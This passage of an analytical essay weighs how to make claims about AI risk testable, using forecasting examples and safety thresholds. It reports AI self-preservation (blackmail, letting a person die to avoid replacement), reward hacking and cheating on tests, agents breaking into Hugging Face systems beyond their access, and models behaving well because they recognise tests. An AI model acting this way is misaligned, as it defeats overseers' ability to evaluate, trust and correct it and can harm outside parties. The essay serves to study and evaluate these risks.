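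The dispute therefore depends on whether Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about training justifies suspicion. Barnett and colleagues think it doesn't, because evolution could adjust only the genome, while training adjusts every connection in the network that produces the behaviour. They think training is more like a person's upbringing than like evolution. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

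### Human flaws or alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing models. In If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the book's website, they accept that AI is helpful to most people most of the time. They argue that a benevolent AI and one with strange drives would both behave this way, so the evidence has to come from unusual cases. They list six:

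- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed, attempted blackmail and left itself secret notes.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine of ten models let a person die to avoid being replaced, or at least acted this out.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on difficult coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
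- Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions, in some cases with suicidal consequences.

They say these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are distinctly human, since people also cheat, flatter and blackmail, and Hitler was a person. They think the list supports a theory of "human drives" instead.

The labels "human" and "alien" predict little about a model's behaviour. People have done almost everything that a chatbot could imitate in words, so "human" excludes very little, and "alien" can cover anything a developer didn't intend. To test one label against the other, we would need cases in which people and models face the same situation. S.K., who answered the Mechanize essay on LessWrong, suggests one. xAI had reportedly told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and Grok called itself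 MechaHitler. Hardly any employee would respond to such an instruction that way. S.K. also mentions GPT-4o's habit of writing about spirals, which has no obvious human equivalent.

There is also good reason to expect AI to resemble people in some ways. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives them human-like concepts of honesty and harm. But this resemblance wouldn't make AI safe. As one reader replied to Barnett and colleagues, a single person who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster, because he would have preferences that other people don't share.

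The six cases are better evidence for a more modest claim, that developers can't yet reliably produce the behaviour they want. The book's website illustrates this with chatbots that can explain why encouraging a delusion is harmful and then encourage one. Such failures are evidence against the view that making AI behave well is easy, and much weaker evidence against the view that it is difficult but manageable, because people who hold the second view also expect failures.

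### What would reassure the authors?

Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behaviour because developers train for it. They argue that a model that has learned to say it is friendly will say so whatever its drives are. The argument is reasonable for what models say, but weaker for what they do in situations they weren't trained for. If bad behaviour in unusual cases is evidence about a model's drives, good behaviour in equally unusual cases should be too.

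They also warn that lessons from today's models may not apply to superintelligence, because an AI that redesigned itself could be very different. That would weaken both their six cases and the reassuring ones as evidence. One reader of the exchange doubted that they would have changed their minds if none of the six had happened. If that reader is right, the cases illustrate a belief they hold for other reasons.

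Yudkowsky has treated at least one result as good news. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have predicted this and called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far. If training an AI to behave badly in one way makes it behave badly in others, training it to be good in some ways may also make it good in others.

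This shows that evidence can affect at least one part of his view. But *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, argues that even an AI with a sound concept of goodness might not pursue it, because nobody knows how to make an AI robustly pursue one of its concepts. This may be true, but it moves the disagreement from whether AI has the right concept to whether the concept controls its actions. Yudkowsky and Soares would need to say what result would reassure them about that.

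### Safety that nobody can rehearse

Their strongest reply is that the decisive test comes too late. Developers can find and correct an AI's faults before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, but after that a serious fault could leave no one alive to correct it. Every safety method must therefore work the first time it is used on an AI that powerful, although developers have only tried it on weaker ones. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, another of Carlsmith's essays, calls the same problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

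Even if an AI system's good behaviour today were all sincere, it would be limited evidence of how the system would behave when the stakes are higher. Similarly, a bank clerk who has never stolen from a till containing £50 may be honest, but we have learned little about what he would do with £50 million and no chance of being caught.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between the time before AI could take over the world and the time after. Microsoft is hard to control but can't take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar middle range, where it can resist people in only some circumstances. Developers could learn from its failures there, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, when models became far more controllable. The alarmed side can accept all this and still say that some AI will eventually be the first that could take over, so the important question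 is whether lessons from the middle range will still apply to that AI.

Engineers sometimes succeed at things they can't rehearse in full. In 2012, NASA lowered the Curiosity rover onto Mars from a hovering platform without having tried the whole landing on Earth, where the gravity and air are different. It had tested the parachute, the engines and the software separately. This is a reason not to assume that a first attempt must fail. But a capable AI might change its behaviour because it is being tested, a problem NASA didn't face.

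Even if nobody can test the final step in advance, the two sides should expect different results before then. If Barnett and colleagues are right, faults that developers correct in one generation of models should mostly stay corrected in the next. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, corrected faults should keep returning in forms that are harder to notice as models become more capable. Either side could state this as a forecast about the next two generations, although that would not test the final step itself.

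### Predictions that did come true

Kokotajlo also replies that people who feared AI did make risky predictions, but against different opponents. For years, many experts doubted that anyone alive would see AI capable of most intellectual work, or expected it to remain a passive tool. The alarmed side predicted capable systems that act on their own, and events have moved strongly in that direction. He compares them to people in a burning room who predict that the fire will spread. The fire's growth has shown them to be right against everyone who expected it to go out, but it has not yet tested their disagreement with anyone who expects it to spread without hurting anybody.

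These successes can raise the probability of catastrophe without providing any evidence that AI would be hostile. Suppose a forecaster gave a 20 per cent chance that somebody would build extremely capable AI this century, and a 50 per cent chance that such an AI would cause a catastrophe, making her overall probability 10 per cent. If progress convinces her that the first chance is 90 per cent, her overall probability rises to 45 per cent, although she has learned nothing about the second. She is right to be more worried, but a critic who always expected capable AI and disputes only the second estimate has no reason to become more worried.

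Critics on LessWrong pointed out that MIRI, in its early writings, expected AI to come from a clever program written by a small team, and gave too little weight to computing power. Kokotajlo replied that better algorithms have produced about half of the progress. He has also forecast AI capabilities with dates and probabilities, which largely meets Barnett's demand for earlier predictions, and Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable.

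### Turning the test on the optimists

The optimists' case may be just as hard to test. Andreessen asserts in his a16z essay that AI has no goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. If an AI system broke into a company's computers without anyone telling it to, he could say that it was only executing code, and he could say the same of a system that did as it was told. His argument is about what AI is, so it doesn't predict whether AI systems will stay within their instructions. He also claims that people control AI, which is testable.

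Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, provide some evidence that optimists and pessimists about existential risk share this problem. They used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs. The two sides mostly disagreed about what causes what and what will happen next, and rarely about current facts.

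For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI as a spam filter blocks junk mail, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. They agree about current technology. Guests on one podcast aren't a fair sample of expert opinion, and people don't always state their real reasons. Still, the finding fits Kokotajlo's view that today's observations often fail to separate the two sides. Lawfare's review of the book likewise concluded that the book's thesis is unproven. The review says Yudkowsky and Soares perhaps can't settle how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

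When researchers do demonstrate bad behaviour, optimists often have an explanation ready. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that people dismiss such demonstrations as artificial or toy cases, even when the researchers only meant to show that the behaviour was possible. Each explanation in the table is sometimes correct, so it is useful to ask what would count against it.

| Explanation | What it may explain | What would count against it |
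|---|---|---|
| "The test was misconfigured" | How the model gained access it shouldn't have had | Models with similar access in ordinary use also misuse it |
| "It's a human-like flaw" | Why the behaviour looks familiar | Models do it far more often than people in the same position |
| "The researchers provoked it" | Why it happened in the experiment | It also happens under ordinary instructions |

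The first explanation is the easiest to overuse. An unlocked door explains how a visitor got into an office, but not why he searched the desks. If an optimist applies one of these explanations to every incident, without saying how serious or frequent incidents would have to be before it no longer applied, no evidence short of a catastrophe will count against the optimistic theory.

### The Hugging Face attack

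In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. It found that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Both sides could claim to have expected this. Eight months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible risks from AI were those with precedents in existing systems. They named reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score at the expense of the task its developers intended. The agents' apparent interest in the scorer fits that description well. But Barnett and colleagues had also called harmful behaviour rare and models increasingly controllable. More than half of these agents took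 part, so it is hard to call the behaviour rare, at least in that setting.

The book's website had cited cheating on coding tasks as evidence that AI pursues ends nobody intended, and the attack fits that claim too. It doesn't fit the idea that an AI will behave perfectly until it can win, because the agents had no prospect of taking over the world and people discovered what they had done. The attack counts only slightly against S.K.'s suggestion that models unaware of any chance to escape or take over might not bother to try, since breaking into one company is far short of a takeover. It counts most against Andreessen's claim that people control AI.

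The next table shows how the attack might change the views of someone who had considered three hypotheses. The numbers are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of such an attack | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can already make AI reliably obedient | 40% | 0.05 | 7.7% |
| AI pursues scores in harmful ways, but developers can correct this | 40% | 0.40 | 61.5% |
| AI has aims that will lead to catastrophe | 20% | 0.40 | 30.8% |

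The attack raises the probability of catastrophe by about half, but it doesn't favour that hypothesis over the second one. Both gain at the expense of the first. It is therefore fair for an alarmed forecaster to say that the attack made her more worried, and for Barnett and colleagues to say that it didn't refute them.

Neither the essay nor the website had given a probability for an attack like this, so anyone who supplies one now already knows that it happened. An optimist might say 0.6 for the second hypothesis and 0.2 for the third, and a pessimist might reverse those numbers. Next time, both sides could say in advance how often they expect agents to attack outside systems after OpenAI's repairs, and whether they expect the agents to hide the attacks from the people supervising them. Continued attacks would count against the claim that developers can correct the problem, and concealment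 would be harder to explain as mere interest in a score.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can behave well in a test because it is safe or because it detects the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evidence of the second explanation. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained models to consult rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information from a user. Across a broad set of tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

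The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the large apparent improvement came from models recognising tests more often, and that part would not carry over to ordinary use.

Later models made the problem worse. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published the same month, Anthropic reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. By February 2026, Apollo had found so much awareness of testing in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counts of such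 remarks probably understate how often models recognise tests.

The table shows how this affects the evidence from a passed test. It assumes that a hostile model misbehaves in 40 per cent of the tests it does not recognise and in none that it recognises, while a safe model passes 98 per cent of tests whether or not it recognises them. The starting probability that the model is hostile is 20 per cent, and the last column assumes that the results of the 20 tests are independent.

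| Share of tests a hostile model recognises | Likelihood ratio of one pass | Probability of hostility after one pass | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 13% | Under 0.01% |
| Half | 0.82 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 90 per cent | 0.98 | 19.7% | 14% |
| All | 1.02 | 20.3% | 27% |

If the model recognises no tests, 20 passes are almost conclusive evidence that it is safe. If it recognises nine in ten, they are only weak evidence. In the last row, a perfect record makes hostility more likely, because a safe model would probably have failed at least one test. Anyone who relies on that row must also accept that a single failure would rule out a hostile model of this kind.

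A model can recognise a test without having bad intentions, just as a conscientious employee notices when an inspector visits. Recognition doesn't always make a model behave better, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that it can also lead to misbehaviour, since agents trying to work out how a scorer operates evidently know they are being scored.

The claim "it behaved well only because it knew it was a test" is falsifiable if researchers can vary whether the model believes it is being tested. They can give it two versions of the same task, one copied closely from real use, and check separately that the model can't tell that version from real use. If it misbehaves much more often in the realistic version, the suspicion was justified. If it behaves equally well in both, anyone who suspected this should become less confident. An alarmed forecaster who responds, without independent evidence,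 that the model must have recognised the realistic version too is again counting every result as support.

### Evidence from inside the model

Some evidence doesn't depend on how a model behaves. When a model processes text, it computes many numbers called activations. Researchers can record these while the model gives honest and deceptive answers, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo did this with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In their tests, a probe set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary answers caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive ones.

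Even at this accuracy, most of the probe's flags could be wrong in ordinary use. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 innocent answers, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the method promising but not yet a robust defence.

Researchers can also change a model's internal states and see how it behaves. Anthropic suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising a test. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, which is direct evidence that some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test. Without this method, Anthropic could only have guessed at that dependence from what the model wrote.

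Access to a model's internals can also reveal a hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in the systems that grade AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find it. Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helped, and searching the training data was useful as well as studying the internals.

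In the probe and auditing studies, the researchers already knew which answers were deceptive or what the hidden aim was, because they had arranged the deception themselves. Nobody has that knowledge about a model that might really be plotting. A probe trained on arranged examples may have learned to detect a model acting out a lie, and might miss deception that developed during training without anyone intending it. By late 2026, no developer appeared to have published a method that could show that one of its leading models had no hidden aims.

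Finding a plan to deceive is therefore much easier to interpret than finding nothing. Suppose a probe would detect a hostile model's deception 60 per cent of the time and would wrongly report deception in a safe model 5 per cent of the time. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.05, or 12, and a negative one has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42. If the probability of hostility was 20 per cent beforehand, a positive result would raise it to 75 per cent and a negative one would lower it to just under 10. The negative result would be stronger evidence of safety than a passed test that a hostile model would probably have recognised as a test, but only if the 60 per cent figure were right. Researchers can't measure that figure until they have found some hostile models or made convincing substitutes.

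## Defects that can be repaired, and what repair costs

A forecaster can fix most wording defects in an afternoon, but it is harder to fix them without changing what the claim is about. Each detail she adds makes the claim easier to check, though it can also move the claim further from what first worried or excited her.

### One claim, repaired step by step

The claim "AI is beginning to automate AI research" arguably became true the first time a program completed a line of code for a researcher, but a sceptic can deny it as long as any researcher still has a job. Seven additions make it testable. All the numbers are illustrative, and other values would also be reasonable.

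The claim needs a quantity, such as the number of research projects that an AI system takes from a question to a written result. Fixing the quantity prevents an enthusiast from citing the share of code that AI writes in one year and the hours it saves in the next, depending on which looks better. A threshold of 25 projects out of 50 replaces the word "beginning". Without a threshold, an enthusiast could say the claim was true after one finished project, and a sceptic could still deny it after 49. A deadline of 31 December 2028 prevents the enthusiast from saying indefinitely that automation is on its way.

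The procedure has to specify where the projects come from and what counts as success. Research groups could supply 60 questions they have answered but not published, with ten held in reserve. For each project, three reviewers would compare the system's report with one written by people, without knowing which is which. The system would get credit if at least two reviewers rated its report as equally good or better. Setting these rules in advance prevents either side from choosing a test that suits it after seeing the results.

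The test's conditions rule out later excuses, such as an enthusiast blaming a failure on poor software or a sceptic attributing a success to hidden human help. The system must be one that its developer sells or uses in its own research, and the developer can choose the software it runs with. The system gets one attempt at each project, with a week and $5,000 of computing, but no human help or internet access. A project on which it cheats counts as a failure, and a reserve project replaces any whose answer turns out to have leaked.

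"Equally good" still needs a comparison group, or the enthusiast will picture first-year students and the sceptic the best laboratory in the world. The human reports could come from pairs of researchers who have each published at least three papers in the field. They get four weeks per project and ordinary software, but no AI. Finally, a testing organisation that takes no money from AI developers runs the test and publishes its ruling by 31 March 2029, so that the two sides don't issue their own.

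Suppose the best system gets credit for 31 projects. The claim is true, and a sceptic who gave it a 5 per cent chance has a poor forecast on her record. She can still argue that research involves more than these projects, but not that the system only beat students. If the system gets credit for 12, the claim is false, and the poor forecast belongs to an enthusiast who gave it an 80 per cent chance.

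A disputed result is a better test of the wording. Suppose the system gets credit for 26 projects, and then a rival company shows that the answers to three of them were in the system's training data. The judge replaces those three from the reserve, and the system succeeds at only one of the replacements. The total falls to 24, one short of the 25 required, so the claim fails. Luck matters this close to the threshold. If the projects are independent, a system with a true success rate of 45 per cent would still reach 25 more than a quarter of the time. Totals of 24 and 25 are therefore almost the same evidence about AI, although they lead to opposite rulings. The judge should publish the total along with the ruling, so that people can use the ruling to score forecasters and the total to measure AI progress.

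This test would be expensive, since the human pairs alone would need 400 weeks of researchers' time, or about eight years of work for one person. It also leaves out part of the original claim, because researchers at AI companies decide which questions are worth asking and run experiments that cost far more than $5,000. An AI system could pass the test even though no company trusts it with that work, or fail and still make the researchers it assists much faster.

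Other repairs take little effort. When Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers' safety frameworks, the gap between ordinary and best practice was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The median developer scored 20 per cent on governance, but one that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 75. For risk analysis, the figures were 17 and 39 per cent. Companies evidently know more about assigning oversight than about measuring risk, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear justification. Publishing a log of changes, with reasons, would take almost no effort and would help outsiders judge whether a change corrected a mistake or weakened a commitment.

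### A shared threshold for cyber attack, but not for biology

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues tried a repair of this kind. They wanted a minimum threshold that every developer could share and outsiders could audit. They started from the expected harm of each kind of attack, which is the number of attempts per year times the probability of success times the harm per success. The extra harm from AI is the amount a model adds to the total across all kinds of attack.

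They assume, for example, 80 million attempts to steal passwords through fake messages each year, a 10 per cent success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, which comes to $80 billion. If a model raised attempts to 88 million and the success rate to 11 per cent, the total would be $96.8 billion, an increase of $16.8 billion.

They then multiply the extra harm by a factor for access, which is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers, below 1 if the company vets its users, and possibly above 1 if anyone can download the model. For a publicly accessible model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they estimate about $68 billion of extra harm a year. To bring this below $1 billion, a company would have to cut effective access to about 1.5 per cent of the public level.

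The $1 billion benchmark comes from California's SB-53, which applies it to a single incident. Nearly three quarters of the $68 billion comes from huge numbers of small crimes, so exceeding the benchmark this way doesn't mean the model would cause a catastrophe as the law defines it, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They also leave out how AI helps defenders, although about $18 billion would remain even if defenders cancelled out all the extra harm from the small crimes.

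Because most of the inputs to these dollar figures are only illustrative, the proposed threshold instead uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the entire attack was distinguishable from zero, within a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts chosen in advance. No model had completed the attack before 2026. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI added safeguards under its own policy, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold to trigger. The shared threshold would have applied to both models.

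The statistical rule also needs repair. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero, to prevent one lucky run from triggering the threshold. But the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so one lucky run would still trigger it. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25 per cent. Requiring it to exceed 2 per cent would fix this, since ten attempts would then have to include at least two successes. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 50.

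Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons but do not propose a threshold that anyone could apply now. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has observed any of the three quantities in the formula, whereas researchers can use breach reports and simulated networks to correct a wrong estimate about cyber attacks. Anterola and colleagues also couldn't find a test that was hard enough for current models, accepted by several organisations and broad enough to cover the whole process from plan to attack.

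Anthropic's trials, which measure how much a model helps people write a workable plan, come closest. Claude Opus 4 improved the plans' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no published margins of error, so both the rise and the fall may be noise.

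Scores on written plans also provide little information about the practical stages, which are the main obstacle. Suppose an attack has three stages, and AI raises the chance of success at the planning stage from 50 to 100 per cent. If each of the two practical stages still has a 1 per cent chance, the overall chance only rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the evidence a future threshold would need, mainly expert estimates of how much AI helps at the practical stages. This is less satisfying than a numerical threshold, but a number set without such evidence would only appear to repair the defect.

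### Testing for a break in the rate of progress

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure the pace of AI progress instead of harm. Their test has three steps:

1. Measure each model's ability with an index that combines many benchmarks.
2. Calculate a company's normal rate of improvement over a fixed past period.
3. Compare a new model with one that the company released at least three months earlier. The threshold is an improvement at least five times as fast as normal.

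The past period has to stay fixed. If the company kept recalculating its normal rate from recent models, a steady acceleration would raise that rate along with the score, and the indicator might never trigger.

They tried the test on Mythos Preview, which scored 161. Opus 4.5 had scored 145 when Anthropic released it 134 days earlier, so the rate of improvement was about 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's earlier models had improved by about 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, well short of 5. They read the scores off a graph, and Anthropic had calculated them with its own choice of benchmarks, but small errors wouldn't close a gap that large.

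A factor of five for three months follows from OpenAI's wording, but it also matches Anthropic's twofold criterion in one respect. The extra progress is

(speed relative to normal − 1) × duration.

Working at five times the normal speed for a quarter of a year gives one extra year of progress (4 × 0.25), as does working at twice the normal speed for a full year (1 × 1). Mythos Preview's 134 days gave about 0.6 of an extra year.

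The two criteria's thresholds correspond to the same amount of extra progress, but the criteria give very different results for a long, moderate acceleration. A company that improved at four times its normal rate for two years would gain six extra years of progress without triggering a threshold of five times normal. A threshold of one extra year of progress within any twelve months would catch both this acceleration and a short burst at five times the normal rate.

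The rule also gives a company a reason to delay a release. If a model gains 30 points in four months, its rate is 90 points a year, or 5.5 times Anthropic's old rate. If the company waits two more months to release it, the rate falls to 60 points a year, or 3.7 times the old rate. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to count from the day a model becomes available inside the company, but when that date isn't public, outsiders would need an audit to find it.

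Even an honestly obtained result wouldn't show that AI had caused the acceleration, because a company might have bought more computers. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may call for stronger safeguards whatever its cause. That is a good reason to use the test for safety policy, but a weaker reason to use it to decide whether AI has automated research.

### A bet on five pictures

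In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a repair that he and a commenter called Vitor agreed on in a comment thread. In June 2022, image generators could draw all the objects in a description but often combined them wrongly, such as by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of on the fox he was holding. Alexander expected the problem to go away within months. Vitor thought that solving it might require solving AI as a whole.

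Alexander and Vitor bet $100 on whether, by 1 June 2025, the best available model could draw at least three of five described scenes correctly in every detail, with ten tries at each. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide. Robots could stand in for people, because some models refused to draw humans.

Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory with pictures from Google's Imagen. His readers objected, so Surge AI, a data-labeling company, asked its staff to check the pictures. They accepted only one. In the rejected pictures, the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited. The table shows how the score changed.

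| Date | Model | Who scored it | Correct scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, and Gwern agreed he had won | 5 |

A LessWrong user gave Imagen 3 four out of five in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, while Alexander gave it three. The wording was also ambiguous. One description mentions a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat, and Surge AI's staff had to decide which of them should wear the hat and chose the cat.

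The bet survived these disputes because its terms were public and the deadline was still far off when Alexander made his mistake. By the deadline, the result was so clear that the ambiguities hardly mattered. Gwern had to be generous only in judging the basketball, which he was willing to call red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet on its specific terms but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to understand and build wholes from their parts. Alexander's own article partly supports Marcus, because ChatGPT 4o failed when Alexander gave it a longer description with more objects. Five pictures were a poor test of such a general ability. They were a sensible test of Vitor's prediction, though, and the result is fairly strong evidence against his view that the problem might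 be as hard as AI itself.

### Letting a panel decide

Naming a judge makes a ruling possible, but forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the technology. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether an image model would satisfy Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, by the end of 2023. According to Alexander, the forecasters put the chance at 90 per cent and users of prediction markets put it at 62 per cent. Chen accepted two scenes, but three were required. Some of the forecasters may have judged the pace of AI correctly but misjudged how strict Chen would be about details such as a bell on a llama's tail.

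*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, counts AGI as having arrived once most members of a panel agree that it has. To qualify, the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it did. These forecasts imply a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050, rather than 50, because the median date applies only to the cases in which AGI arrives before 2100.

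A majority vote can settle cases that no list of tasks foresaw, and one stubborn member can't block it. But the result depends on the members' opinions, which can change even when the machines don't. Suppose 48 members of a panel of 100 agree in March that AGI exists, and 53 agree in September after using the same model for longer. By the panel's rule, AGI arrived between the two votes, although the model hadn't changed. Members will also retire or die long before 2100, and whoever chooses their replacements could change the result without persuading anyone. The organisers could limit these problems by fixing the rules for replacing members, holding votes on set dates and publishing the totals, so that readers could see how small a shift in opinion had changed the result.

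### What sceptics and worried experts agreed to watch

Even a well-built indicator may not change many minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes an attempt in April and May 2023 to find indicators that would. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on a test that both sides accept. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with eleven experts who were worried about AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried expert spent 31.

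The forecasters disagreed about the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition required either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Everyone would know what the forecasters had meant, but no judge in 2100 could confirm that a collapse would last a million years.

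Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the groups and the organisers proposed about 250 indicators, mostly events that would either happen or not by 2030. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

The best shared indicator was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that such a demonstration would worry them. If nobody found this after years of further progress, the worried experts would become somewhat less worried. Otherwise, the worried experts learned most from questions about making AI safe, and the sceptics from questions about lethal technologies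 and AI seeking power. Popular topics such as AI's effect on the economy mattered little to either group.

Rosenberg and colleagues expected the best indicator to shrink the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5 per cent. Over eight weeks of discussion, the sceptics' median forecast had risen only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried experts' had fallen only from 25 to 20 per cent. Several of the worried experts attributed their change to governments and the public taking AI more seriously, not to anything the sceptics had said.

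Part of the reason is arithmetic. Nobody can expect a test to move their own forecast on average, so two people who agree on how likely an indicator is to trigger can't expect the average gap between their forecasts to shrink. The table gives two illustrative cases, both starting with a worried expert at 20 per cent and a sceptic at 1 per cent.

| Forecaster | Chance that the indicator triggers | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
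|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert, when they agree about the indicator | 30% | 34% | 14% |
| Sceptic, when they agree about the indicator | 30% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Worried expert, when they disagree about it | 60% | 26% | 11% |
| Sceptic, when they disagree about it | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

When they agree on how likely the indicator is to trigger, the gap will be 31.6 points if it triggers and 13.6 if it doesn't. At a 30 per cent chance of triggering, the average is 19 points, the same as before. When they disagree on how likely it is, the gap will be 20.5 points if it triggers and 10.5 if it doesn't. Someone who takes the midpoint of their estimates, 35 per cent, would expect a gap of 14 points. So an indicator brings people together on average only if they predict its result differently. In the Institute's earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about AI in the near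 future while disagreeing about extinction, so such indicators were bound to be scarce.

Rosenberg and colleagues add other explanations. The years to 2030 are a small part of the time to 2100. A sceptic whose probability is 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of it ever rising to 1 per cent. The participants may also have missed better indicators, which is hard to rule out after one attempt with 22 people.

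The result isn't unusual for this kind of exercise. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had taken part in such projects whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34 per cent reported some change, 24 per cent none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated, often because both theories had become more precise. The AI exercise was also useful despite little agreement, because each side now has a written statement of what would change the other's mind, and most of the questions will have answers by 2030.

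### Irrelevance, technicalities and worn-out tests

Insisting on a test that both sides accept can make the test less relevant. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, an experiment from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that researchers may settle for testing a peripheral prediction because every theory addresses it. A sceptic and an alarmed forecaster could easily agree to test whether a model can copy its own files, even though neither cares much about the answer.

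A claim can also come true on a technicality. Rosenberg and colleagues discuss the question "Will an AI resist being shut down?" Someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system defying a government, while a sceptic may expect something harmless that only technically counts. Both would accept the ruling, but neither would learn much from it. More detail helps only if people read it the same way. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced its results on LessWrong, a reader asked whether one criterion required only that an AI's remaining copies start new ones when somebody switches a copy off, or that it break into secure computing centres and run there, which would be far harder. Sample rulings could prevent some of this confusion. Before anyone made a forecast, the question's writers would describe five or six imaginary cases and say how they would rule on each.

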